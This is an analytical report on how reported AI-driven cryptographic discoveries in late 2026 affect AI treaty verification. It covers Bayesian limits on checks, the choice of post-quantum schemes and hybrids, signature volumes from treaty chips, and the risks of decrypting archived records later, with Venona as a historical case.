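On December 2, 2026, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, partly because AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The same day, in a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it said the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". *多家AI企业取得密码学新发现，美国国家安全局警告：构成“重大威胁”* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, relayed a Reuters report that the agencies had not answered repeated requests to explain how the two statements were consistent.

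An accompanying advisory told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin note in *Feds* (2026) that the NSA did not say anyone had broken or weakened these methods, and that its current rules for national security systems already don't allow any of them. Mark Dalton, in the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), finds the word "immediately" hard to reconcile with a six-step plan that will take months or years.

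The next day eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to migrate. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said he had been briefed and that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), the Financial Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research and restrict it to small teams.

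The two companies confirmed the discoveries on December 5 in a joint statement posted by Anthropic (2026). Each company's researchers had been testing unreleased models when they discovered, independently of the other company, flaws in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice cryptography papers Anthropic published on November 30. The companies said they had promptly told the US government, but they named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They also said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

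*NSA teme que IA coloque em risco um dos pilares da segurança* (Volz and Savage, 2026), a New York Times article also published in Brazil, linked the discoveries to a common encryption standard. According to the summary in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), the article's sources said that the standard was elliptic-curve cryptography, that the attack would not need a quantum computer, and that it affected only a weaker version. Anthropic had reportedly known since October at the latest, and OpenAI reproduced the result in November. Neither the companies nor the agencies have published the size of the vulnerable keys or the resources an attack would require.

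### What outsiders could infer

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". AI companies had found what the NSA called a significant threat, and he reasoned that the attack had to be classical because a new quantum algorithm would hardly be a significant threat without better quantum computers. He also examined the list of methods that operators should look for. It includes elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and so covers P-256, one of the two most widely used curves. It also includes EdDSA, a signature scheme that usually runs on the other one, Curve25519, as well as pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about the same size. RSA isn't on the list, and the NSA still accepts RSA-3072 and P-384 as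 stopgaps.

Ryan Hurst trusts Valsorda's judgment but doubts, in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), that the list means so much. The NSA had already chosen P-384 and RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more in older guidance, so the list would have looked much the same without any new attack. He suspects the simpler reason for the urgency is that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly it replaces its systems.

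Hurst is right about the list, which is very weak evidence for either view if it would have looked the same either way. But Valsorda also pointed out that the NSA, which had long recommended against hybrids, now allowed one that combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM, apparently because it is the quickest option to deploy. The New York Times report then named elliptic curves, so his conclusion looks more likely to be right than it did on December 2, although a "weaker version" could mean some special family of curves rather than all the short ones. Other specialists were unconvinced in the first days. Huxiu reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi played down the inference, and that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, said RSA was unbroken and elliptic curves were reliable. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*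 (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Andy Wang (2026) proposes a bolder theory in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*. Wang suspects that the NSA already had an expensive but workable attack on 256-bit elliptic curves in 2015, and made it public only because AI systems could now find it too. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list, kept P-384, brought back RSA, and advised vendors who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. If Wang is right, the NSA's lead lasted about 11 years, well within the historical range. However, the 2015 list also dropped AES-128 and SHA-256, which nobody considers broken, so the NSA may have been raising its security level across the board. Britain also described the discovery as new, which conflicts with Wang's theory, though Britain heard about it from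 the Americans.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The discovery concerned algorithms in current use, and the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the attack required a quantum computer. He saw no immediate threat and expected the attack to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. That is less reassuring for a treaty, where the likely attackers are states. The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). The NCSC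 kept its existing migration timetable.

In China, *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026), published in Beijing Daily, gave a neutral account of the American warning. Huxiu's article focuses on the practical work of migration, especially in firmware signing and hardware roots of trust, where changing the algorithm may require new devices. The Russian site SecurityLab (2026), in its account of the New York Times report, writes that American officials fear Chinese developers will repeat the discovery and read encrypted data that Chinese intelligence may have been collecting for 15 years.

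Each government therefore has some reason to suspect the other. Suppose a treaty between the two had relied on 256-bit curves in the autumn of 2026. If the press accounts are right, American companies, and then their government, would have known of a weakness in the scheme for a few weeks while China did not. The United States did eventually warn the public, which it had not done in 1974, and China can respond by migrating too. But China would still have to guess which of its older messages the Americans can read.

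The next discovery may come with less warning. The NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rules could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused work. Tangermann reports that the NSA denied slowing technology down and said it was working with the labs on defence. Keeping dangerous methods from criminals is a sensible aim, but a foreign government would notice that one treaty party sees every new break first. If publication stopped, it might also suspect a secret discovery. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and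 wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb.

### How a small suspicion weakens a check

Suppose B believes there is a 90% chance that A is complying. An honest A always passes B's check, and a cheating A that can't break the scheme passes 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 states like A, 900 would be honest and pass, and 5 of the 100 cheaters would also pass. So if A passes, the probability that it is cheating is 5 in 905, or about 0.55%.

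Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a cheater has a break, in which case it always passes. Out of the 100 cheaters, 20 pass by using a break and another 4 pass by luck. The probability rises to 24 in 924, or 2.6%. In general, if *c* is the prior chance of cheating, *m* the chance that a cheater without a break passes, and *b* the chance that a cheater has a break, then

P(cheating | pass) = *c*(*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*) / (1 − *c* + *c*(*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*)).

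| Chance that a cheater has a break | Cheaters who pass | Chance that a passing party is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.55% |
| 5% | 9.75% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 24% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, B has learned nothing from the check and is back at its original 10%.

Repeating the check barely helps if the scheme may be broken. If a break were impossible, a cheater would need to be lucky every time, and three passes in a row on independent checks would reduce the chance of cheating to about 1 in 72,000. With a 20% chance of a break, the chance of cheating falls only from 2.6% after one pass to 2.2% after three. Further passes can never take it below 2.17%, because a cheater with a break passes every check. A better version of the same check has the same limit. To get below it, B needs evidence that doesn't depend on the scheme, and the treaty has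 to give B the right to collect it.

The 20% figure is only an illustration, but a simple calculation shows roughly when it would be reasonable. The share of time a scheme is secretly broken is roughly the number of secret breaks per year multiplied by the number of years each stays secret. One break every 50 years, each kept secret for ten years, gives 20%. If AI made breaks ten times as frequent and cut the time each stayed secret to a tenth, the share would still be 20%. OpenAI's result came soon after Anthropic's, which suggests that a discoverer's lead over its rivals is getting shorter. Wang expects a Chinese model to match an American discovery within months to a year. Shorter leads would limit the forging of reports, since the parties could replace the scheme once the weakness became public. They would do much less to protect stored records, which a state could decrypt in bulk as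 soon as it had the method.

The same doubt also weakens true accusations. Suppose A cheats in 100 of 1,000 cases, and B obtains a signed record of the violation in half of them. If forgery is impossible, any such record proves that A cheated. But if there is a 5% chance that B could and would forge a record when A is honest, there would be 45 forged records alongside the 50 genuine ones. A neutral state that sees a validly signed record would then put the chance that A is guilty at only 53%. A guilty party would therefore benefit from encouraging that doubt.

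### Why no party can prove that it lacks a break

A state that can break the scheme can prove it at any time. The other side generates a new key pair, hands over the public key and asks for the private one. The state need not reveal its method, since a zero-knowledge proof would be enough, like the one Babbush and colleagues gave for their attack circuits.

No test of this kind can prove that a state is unable to break the scheme, because a state with a break can choose not to use it and respond exactly as a state without one would. For example, a state asked to compute a private key could deliberately fail.

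Inspectors who searched for documents and questioned codebreakers could still miss a break, because it might take up only a few pages or exist only in a mathematician's head, and no intelligence agency will open all its files to a rival. With AI, a government may also sincerely deny having a break while one of its companies is finding it. The US government may have been in that position for part of 2026. Nobody has proved mathematically that any public-key scheme in use is unbreakable. Such a proof for the agreed scheme would settle the question for everyone, but it would also prove that P is not equal to NP, a major open problem in mathematics.

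This leaves the parties with estimates, and a change in an estimate can do damage even if no break exists. Suppose B would lose 50 times as much from undetected cheating by A as from keeping a hidden reserve of computing power. The reserve is then worth having once the chance that A is cheating exceeds 2%. If B's estimate of that chance rises from 0.55% to 2.6%, B gains a reason to build the reserve, although A has changed nothing and may never have looked for a break. If A discovers the reserve, it has evidence that B is cheating and may start to cheat as well. If B's confidence in A's compliance then falls from 90% to 80%, the chance that A is cheating, given that it has passed verification, rises to 5.7%.

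Uncertainty about whether a rival can break a cryptographic scheme is most serious when a treaty relies on that one scheme for most of its verification. States have accepted larger uncertainties in other arms agreements, where they could also rely on satellites, inspectors and spies.

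## Choosing replacement algorithms

A treaty depends less on any single scheme if its designers choose replacements from different branches of mathematics. Post-quantum cryptography has four main families, based on structured lattices, unstructured lattices, error-correcting codes and hash functions. Replacements are needed for both key encapsulation and signatures, and only structured lattices have finished NIST standards for both.

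### Lattices, with and without structure

Lattice schemes hide a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. For example, if the secret is *x* = 2 and *y* = 3 and the equations keep only remainders after division by 17, then 4*x* + 7*y* leaves 12 and 9*x* + 2*y* leaves 7. Anyone could recover the secret from those two results with school algebra. But if the owner adds a small error to each result and publishes 13 and 6, the same algebra gives the wrong answer, *x* = 4 and *y* = 2. An attacker could still try every pair of values in this example, but ML-KEM-1024 has 1,024 unknowns and uses remainders after division by 3,329.

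The computer scientist Oded Regev introduced this problem, *learning with errors* (LWE), in 2005. The error-free results form a regular grid in many dimensions, so recovering the secret means finding the grid point nearest to the published point.

FrodoKEM uses the plain form of the learning-with-errors problem, with random coefficients. ML-KEM fills its table of coefficients with blocks of 256 by 256. A list of 256 numbers determines each block, because every row is the row above shifted by one place, with a change of sign for the number that wraps round. This structure makes the arithmetic much faster and cuts the public key from 21,520 bytes to 1,568. The block length, 256, is the *ring degree*. The number of blocks along each side of the table is the *rank*, which is two, three or four in the three versions of ML-KEM.

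ML-DSA builds signatures from the same kind of blocks as ML-KEM, and both became US standards in August 2024 (Naru News, *What is lattice-based cryptography?*, 2026). Most web browsers and servers already support ML-KEM, while ML-DSA is only starting to appear in software and certificate signing (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). A third scheme, FN-DSA, uses a lattice problem called NTRU that dates from 1996. Its signatures are less than a third the size of ML-DSA's, but making them requires delicate floating-point arithmetic that can leak the key through timing. NIST has not finished the FN-DSA standard.

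NIST passed over FrodoKEM in 2022 because ML-KEM was smaller and faster. ISO, the international standards body, took FrodoKEM up instead.

### Codes and hashes

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. In code-based encryption, the sender adds errors deliberately. The recipient publishes a code that looks random but has a hidden structure, and uses that structure to remove the errors. Everyone else has to decode what looks like a random code, and the best known methods take exponential time. Robert McEliece proposed the idea in 1978. Researchers broke his original key size in 2008, but 48 years of attacks have hardly changed how fast the difficulty of breaking the encryption grows with key size.

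Classic McEliece, the modern version of the McEliece cryptosystem, has a public key of 1.36 million bytes and a ciphertext of 208 bytes. HQC, from 2016, reduces the key to about 7,200 bytes by building a matrix from shifted copies of a row, much as ML-KEM does. It therefore runs a similar risk that attackers could exploit the repeated structure, though it relies on a different branch of mathematics. NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as the backup to ML-KEM and planned to finish the standard in 2027. It left the standardization of Classic McEliece to ISO for the time being.

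Hash-based signatures are even simpler. In a method Leslie Lamport published in 1979, the signer generates 256 pairs of random numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a message's 256-bit hash, the signer reveals one number from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Signing any other message would require at least one number that is still secret, so a forger would have to reverse the hash function. The signer can safely use each set of numbers only once. Ralph Merkle's *hash tree* allows more signatures by hashing many one-time public keys together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one short value represents them all.

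The hash-based schemes LMS and XMSS sign each message with a one-time key from a tree of fixed size, so the signer has to record which keys it has used and can make only a set number of signatures. SLH-DSA, which is also hash-based, needs no record because it picks at random from so many keys that repeats do no harm, but its signatures are much larger. Treaty chips already rely on hash functions for their commitments, so a hash-based signature adds no new mathematical assumption.

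The table gives sizes in bytes at each scheme's highest standard security level, with LMS and XMSS set up for about a million signatures.

| Scheme | Job | Public key | Ciphertext or signature | Problem dates from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-1024 | key encapsulation | 1,568 | 1,568 | 2012 | NIST standard, 2024 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | key encapsulation | 21,520 | 21,696 | 2005 | with ISO |
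| HQC-5 | key encapsulation | 7,237 | 14,421 | 2016 | NIST's chosen backup |
| Classic McEliece | key encapsulation | 1,357,824 | 208 | 1978 | with ISO |
| ML-DSA-87 | signature | 2,592 | 4,627 | 2012 | NIST standard, 2024 |
| FN-DSA-1024 | signature | 1,793 | 1,280 | 1996 | NIST standard unfinished |
| SLH-DSA-256s | signature | 64 | 29,792 | 1979 | NIST standard, 2024 |
| LMS | signature | 56 | 1,772 | 1979 | NIST approval, 2020 |
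| XMSS | signature | 68 | 2,820 | 1979 | NIST approval, 2020 |
| ECDSA P-384 (classical) | signature | 96 | 96 | 1985 | in use |

### How earlier candidates failed

Two well-regarded candidates were broken in 2022 on ordinary computers. Rainbow, one of NIST's three finalists for signatures, relied on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations and had been public since 2005. In February, the cryptographer Ward Beullens recovered a key at its lowest security level in about 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, a key encapsulation scheme from a line of work begun in 2011, relied on the difficulty of finding a path between two elliptic curves. NIST moved it to a fourth round of evaluation in early July. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had used a theorem from 1997 to break its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

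The attacks on SIKE and Rainbow both exploited something the designers had added to make the scheme practical. SIKE's public keys included the positions of some extra points on its curves so that both sides could arrive at the same key. Rainbow arranged its equations in layers to save space. Without these additions, the underlying mathematical problems are still hard to solve.

HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine signature candidates that NIST advanced in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a suitable extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice would let an attacker recover the key by searching a lattice of about half the dimension, but they knew of no such symmetry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found one. The work required for such a search grows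 exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension reduces the work to roughly its square root. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme in July, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

Rainbow survived 17 years of public study and SIKE about 11 before researchers broke them. The module-lattice problem behind ML-KEM dates from 2012, so its age is not very reassuring, although far more people have attacked lattices than worked on SIKE.

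### The lattice papers of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published papers on lattices that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some module-lattice problems, including versions of the one behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The most careful early reading is CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier. For a lattice of ring degree *n* and rank *k*, they give the running time as roughly

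*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*),

where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, this is *quasi-polynomial* in *n*: it grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far more slowly than an exponential.

Leaving out the rank and the hidden constants, the formula gives 2⁶⁴ for a degree of 256 and 2⁸¹ for a degree of 512. Doubling the degree raises the exponent by about a quarter, whereas under the older attacks the exponent roughly doubles. The result is *asymptotic*: it describes how the number of operations grows as *n* becomes very large, and the terms left out here can be enormous at the sizes in use. CIRG tried to optimise the attack and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions. ML-KEM's designers estimate that the best earlier attack on ML-KEM-512 needs about 2¹⁵⁰ operations,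 which is already out of reach. By comparison, Shor's algorithm needs only about 2²⁶ of its most demanding operations to break a 256-bit elliptic curve.

Strengthening ML-KEM and ML-DSA also gives the new algorithm no advantage, because their stronger versions keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank, which is in the exponent of the formula. FN-DSA's stronger version instead doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024. Nobody has a practical attack on FN-DSA either, but an improved version of the new algorithm could well threaten it before the other two.

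The computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his account of the result within a day or so. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), he wrote before the paper came out that nobody could still consider the module problem hard for quantum computers. After reading the paper, he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence on rank (update reproduced in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). Earlier, in April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems but withdrew the claim about a week later, after readers found a bug (Aaronson (2024), *That IACR preprint*).

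The November result still matters because it undermines an assumption behind the choice of key sizes. ML-KEM's designers noted that the best known attacks ignored the block structure, and estimated ML-KEM's strength as if the structure were absent. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design competing schemes, quoted this reasoning in June on the cr.yp.to blog (2026). He added that the theorem linking ML-KEM to the module problem is loose, so ML-KEM could turn out weaker than the problem it relies on. A quantum algorithm now exploits the structure, and CIRG expects people to improve it soon. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes Anthropic itself as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

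Unstructured lattices fared better, since Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on them. It also found no improved classical attack on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, writes that three of Anthropic's other papers strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices. But in September Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, gave a classical algorithm for unstructured LWE that runs in time about 2 to the power *n*/ln ln *n*, up to a constant in the exponent. The gain over a plain exponential is tiny, since ln ln *n* is about 2 for FrodoKEM's 1,344 unknowns and only 3 for a billion. Hu also assumes that the modulus (the number one divides by to get the remainders) is prime, whereas FrodoKEM's is a power of two.

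CIRG mentions a separate group of classical attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic puzzles always take exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI announced the result on October 26, 2026, with a proof that a computer can check (Popular AI (2026), *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Anyone who can solve these puzzles faster can translate a lattice problem into one of them and solve that instead. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart (2026)), a note that ChatGPT wrote at the cryptographer Nigel Smart's prompting, works out an attack of this kind and finds no practical size at which it beats the usual methods. This is because the new algorithm tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a threshold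 far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 2²⁶⁶ (Szeider, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the classical ones. It advises adopters to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and make each scheme quick to replace. It also recommends that NIST and other bodies standardise more diverse schemes, even if they are less efficient, and that AI laboratories report which schemes resisted their attacks and how hard they tried to break them. These reports would be very useful to a treaty designer, because once AI systems are also attacking a scheme, years of human study are weaker evidence that it will stay secure.

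Ryan advises people who already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now, since a rushed change is more likely than the new algorithm to expose their data. That is good advice for a website, which can switch schemes later, but not for treaty records that a rival may already be copying.

### Combining two schemes

A hybrid protects against the failure of one scheme by making the attacker break two. For key encapsulation, the sender uses both schemes and obtains two secrets, *K*₁ and *K*₂, along with the ciphertexts *c*₁ and *c*₂ that carry them. Both ends then compute the session key

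*K* = hash(*K*₁, *K*₂, *c*₁, *c*₂).

An attacker who has broken the first scheme knows *K*₁, but *K*₂ could still be any of 2²⁵⁶ values, and a wrong guess gives an unrelated key. Hashing the ciphertexts as well stops an active attacker from replacing *c*₁ with a different ciphertext for the same secret and learning from the recipient's response.

In a hybrid signature, the chip signs each report with two schemes, and the verifier accepts the report only if both signatures are valid. If one valid signature were enough, a forger would need to break only the weaker scheme. The registry should list the two public keys as a single entry, so that nobody can remove one signature and present the other to a verifier that checks only one.

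In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on live web traffic, paired with the elliptic curve Curve25519. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, anyone who had recorded that traffic still had to break Curve25519 to read it.

There are sensible arguments against hybrids. They need more code, and in a treaty, suspicious engineers on both sides have to inspect all of it. More code also means more bugs, which have exposed far more data than advances in mathematics have. If one of the paired algorithms is classical, the parties will have to migrate again when they drop it. The usual pairing of ML-KEM with an elliptic curve also adds little protection for a record that must stay secret for 25 years. The curve protects the record if an ordinary computer can break ML-KEM, but once a large quantum computer exists, only ML-KEM protects it. The curve may also have the weakness reported in December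 2026.

Two post-quantum schemes make a better pair for long-lived records. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ML-KEM has a 10% chance of being broken within 25 years and Classic McEliece a 5% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both are broken is 0.5%. If there is also a 2% chance that a single discovery breaks both, it rises to about 2.5%, which is still a quarter of the risk of using ML-KEM alone. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how unrelated the two schemes are. FrodoKEM is a weaker partner for ML-KEM than a code-based scheme such as Classic McEliece, because a general advance against lattices would weaken both FrodoKEM and ML-KEM.

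### Signatures from a million chips

If a treaty covers a million chips and each signs one report an hour, they produce 24 million signatures a day. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of signing 512 reports together in a hash tree.

| Scheme | Signature | Each report signed alone | One tree per 512 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 2.3 GB a day | 10.4 GB |
| FN-DSA-1024 | 1,280 bytes | 31 GB | 10.4 GB |
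| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 111 GB | 10.6 GB |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 29,792 bytes | 715 GB | 11.8 GB |

Even 715 GB a day is only 66 megabits per second, about as much as a household broadband line can carry, and a year's worth would fit on about a dozen large hard disks. Computing the signatures is a bigger burden for a small security processor. One SLH-DSA-256s signature takes more than three million hash operations, or about three seconds on a chip that can do a million a second, which is fast enough for an hourly check but too slow for one that runs every second.

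To sign 512 reports together, a processor hashes each report, combines the hashes in pairs through nine levels and signs only the top hash. Checking one report requires the report, the signature and nine neighbouring hashes, one from each level. With SHA-384, the hashes take 9 × 48 = 432 bytes. Each report's share of the SLH-DSA signature is 58 bytes, so the total is 490 bytes per report, compared with 29,792 for a separate signature. A larger tree wouldn't help, because each extra level adds 48 bytes and saves less than that on the signature. The tree would increase the total for P-384, because a P-384 signature is shorter than the nine hashes.

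When a tree covers 512 chips, one processor signs for all of them, so an owner who opens its enclosure and extracts the key can forge the reports of 512 chips instead of one. The table doesn't show this risk. Each chip could instead keep a tree of its own 24 hourly reports and sign it once a day. With SLH-DSA-256s, the signatures for the million chips would total 29.8 GB a day. The verifier already has all 24 reports and can rebuild the tree, so the chip sends no neighbouring hashes. However, the verifier might have to wait up to a day for the signature.

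### A choice for each use

Root keys should use hash-based signatures. A root signs rarely, so large or slow signatures hardly matter, and it has to stay secure for longer than any other key in the system. SLH-DSA-256s has a 64-byte public key, which is shorter than P-384's and would fit in the same mask ROM. LMS and XMSS signatures are smaller and quicker to check, but the factory must reliably keep track of the one-time keys it has used. American rules may determine the choice for one side, because CNSA 2.0 allows LMS and XMSS for signing firmware but leaves out SLH-DSA. Adding a second signature scheme would help little, because a hash function failure bad enough to let anyone forge these signatures would also put the treaty's commitments at risk.

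Routine reports need a fast signature because the chip must respond to the verifier's random number at once, and ML-DSA-87 is the best available choice. At the end of the day, each chip can also sign its hash tree with SLH-DSA, which brings the total to about 141 GB. If the owner learned to forge ML-DSA signatures and replaced a true report with a false one at noon, the evening signature would not match what the verifier had received. A missing evening signature would also be suspicious. As long as nobody had extracted the chip's keys, an owner who could forge ML-DSA signatures would therefore have less than a day before the verifier had grounds to complain.

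Encrypted records should use ML-KEM-1024 combined with Classic McEliece from the first day. Classic McEliece's million-byte public key is much less of a problem here than on the web, because every chip sends its reports to the same few recipients. The verifier can publish one key, and each chip can store a copy in ordinary memory and check it against a hash in secure memory. Each hourly session then needs 208 extra bytes, or 5 GB a day for a million chips, compared with 346 GB for HQC and 521 GB for FrodoKEM. Anyone who stole the verifier's private key could decrypt the Classic McEliece half of every session that used that key, so the verifier should replace the key regularly and destroy the old one. Sending a new public key to all the chips takes 1.36 TB, which is practical once a month but not once an hour. Two parties that want a fresh key for every session should combine ML-KEM-1024 with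 HQC instead, once the HQC standard is finished, and accept the extra traffic.

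## Protecting archived verification records from later decryption

The hybrid of ML-KEM and Classic McEliece protects a report in transit from A's chips to B. The report then goes into an archive, and some types of record stay sensitive far longer than others.

### What the archives would contain

Baker and colleagues describe chips that log their own activity, taps on the network between chips, and interviews with staff. Some of their checks rerun part of a workload to see whether it gives the declared result, so somebody has to store the training data or users' prompts. These could include patients' medical data or a state's classified intelligence.

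| Record | What a rival could learn | Value after 10 years | Value after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload logs | size and timing of A's projects | helps to estimate A's capacity | mostly historical |
| Network captures | pieces of models, training data and code | high if the treaty has slowed progress | mainly the personal and intelligence data |
| Stored training data and prompts | medical and intelligence files, officials' questions to a model | high | high where the people are still alive |
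| Model commitments | nothing if well made, otherwise confirmation of a guess | same as the model | same as the model |
| Inspection reports | floor plans, security gaps, names of staff | high while the building is in use | mainly the names |
| Encrypted transcripts of interviews and consultations | who reported what, and what each side suspected | high | high for informants |

A treaty that caps training should slow the improvement of AI models, and the more it does so, the longer its technical records stay sensitive. A design from 2028 might still be close to the permitted limit in 2038, whereas a ten-year-old model would normally be worth little to a rival.

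Records about people usually stay sensitive longest. The 2009 US classification order automatically declassifies most classified documents after 25 years, but allows 50 years of secrecy for those that would identify human sources or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. An engineer who reports a violation at 30 could still be working in the same industry 25 years later.

The parties could not store all network traffic, so they would have to keep samples. A chip with a 400-gigabit-per-second network link can send 50 GB a second, so complete captures from 100,000 chips could fill about 430 exabytes a day. Prompts are far smaller. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them for a month adds roughly 0.01% to the cost of processing them, so cost alone won't stop anyone from keeping them.

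### Copies that the other party already holds

"Harvest now, decrypt later" attacks usually involve espionage, since a spy has to tap a cable and guess which traffic will be worth reading later. The American executive order of June 2026 warns that foreign actors may already be doing this, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The NSA's December advisory, which Tsai quotes, says that adversaries already are. If 256-bit elliptic curves are as weak as Valsorda suspects, traffic from older connections that relied on them could become readable much sooner than planned.

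Under a treaty, B may receive the same material lawfully. A's chips send reports to B, and A deposits encrypted logs and commitments with B so that A can't alter them later. The files arrive complete, dated and labelled, so B doesn't have to intercept anything or guess what is important. The treaty may even require B to preserve them.

B can already read the reports addressed to it, so the danger is that B could later read the sealed material it holds, which consists of logs that A would open only in a dispute and commitments that A might never open. Third countries that intercept network traffic could later read the reports as well.

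Re-encryption doesn't protect a copy that A has already handed over. If a scheme looks weak in 2034, A can re-encrypt its archive with a better one and ask B to replace the old files. B can agree and delete the old files in front of witnesses, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. Under Mosca's inequality, each file's secrecy period therefore has to start on the day A hands it over, with the encryption it had that day.

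*Venona*, an American project against Soviet cables, is the best-documented case of a state collecting traffic and reading it years later. During the Second World War, Soviet offices in the United States sent many of their messages through commercial telegraph companies, and wartime censors received copies. The US Army began studying them on February 1, 1943. The messages should have been unreadable, because Soviet clerks turned the words into numbers with a codebook and then added digits from a one-time pad. But in early 1942, under pressure from the German invasion, the Soviet organisation that made the pads printed tens of thousands of pages twice.

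A simplified example shows why the duplicates mattered. Suppose a sender encrypts the code numbers 4021 and 4179 with the same pad digits, 7365. Adding each column without carrying gives 1386 and 1434. An eavesdropper who subtracts the second from the first, column by column without borrowing, gets 0952. Subtracting the original code numbers the same way gives the same result, because the pad cancels out. The eavesdropper can then start guessing pairs of words whose code numbers differ by that amount.

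In October 1943, US Army cryptanalysts found that some Soviet cables had been encrypted with duplicate key pages. In December 1946, Meredith Gardner read a two-year-old message that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. Decrypted cables from 1944 led investigators to the physicist Klaus Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. William Weisband, a Soviet agent inside the decryption project, had warned Moscow by 1948, but Moscow could change its practice only for future messages. The project continued until October 1, 1980, when the newest wartime cables were 35 years old, and the US government made it public in 1995.

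Venona depended on a mistake in making keys and was only a partial success. The Americans read about half of the NKVD's 1944 traffic between New York and Moscow, but less than 2% of the traffic from 1942 or 1945. A mathematical break of a key exchange would be worse, since it would allow every session that used the exchange to be decrypted.

### Keeping less, and keeping it at home

The cheapest and strongest defence is to make no record. If a check needs data, the parties can keep it briefly. Baker and colleagues suggest storing it for perhaps days if nobody finds a discrepancy. Brief storage fails when a suspicion arises after the data has been deleted. If a whistleblower comes forward in June about a training run in March, the data needed to rerun it will be gone.

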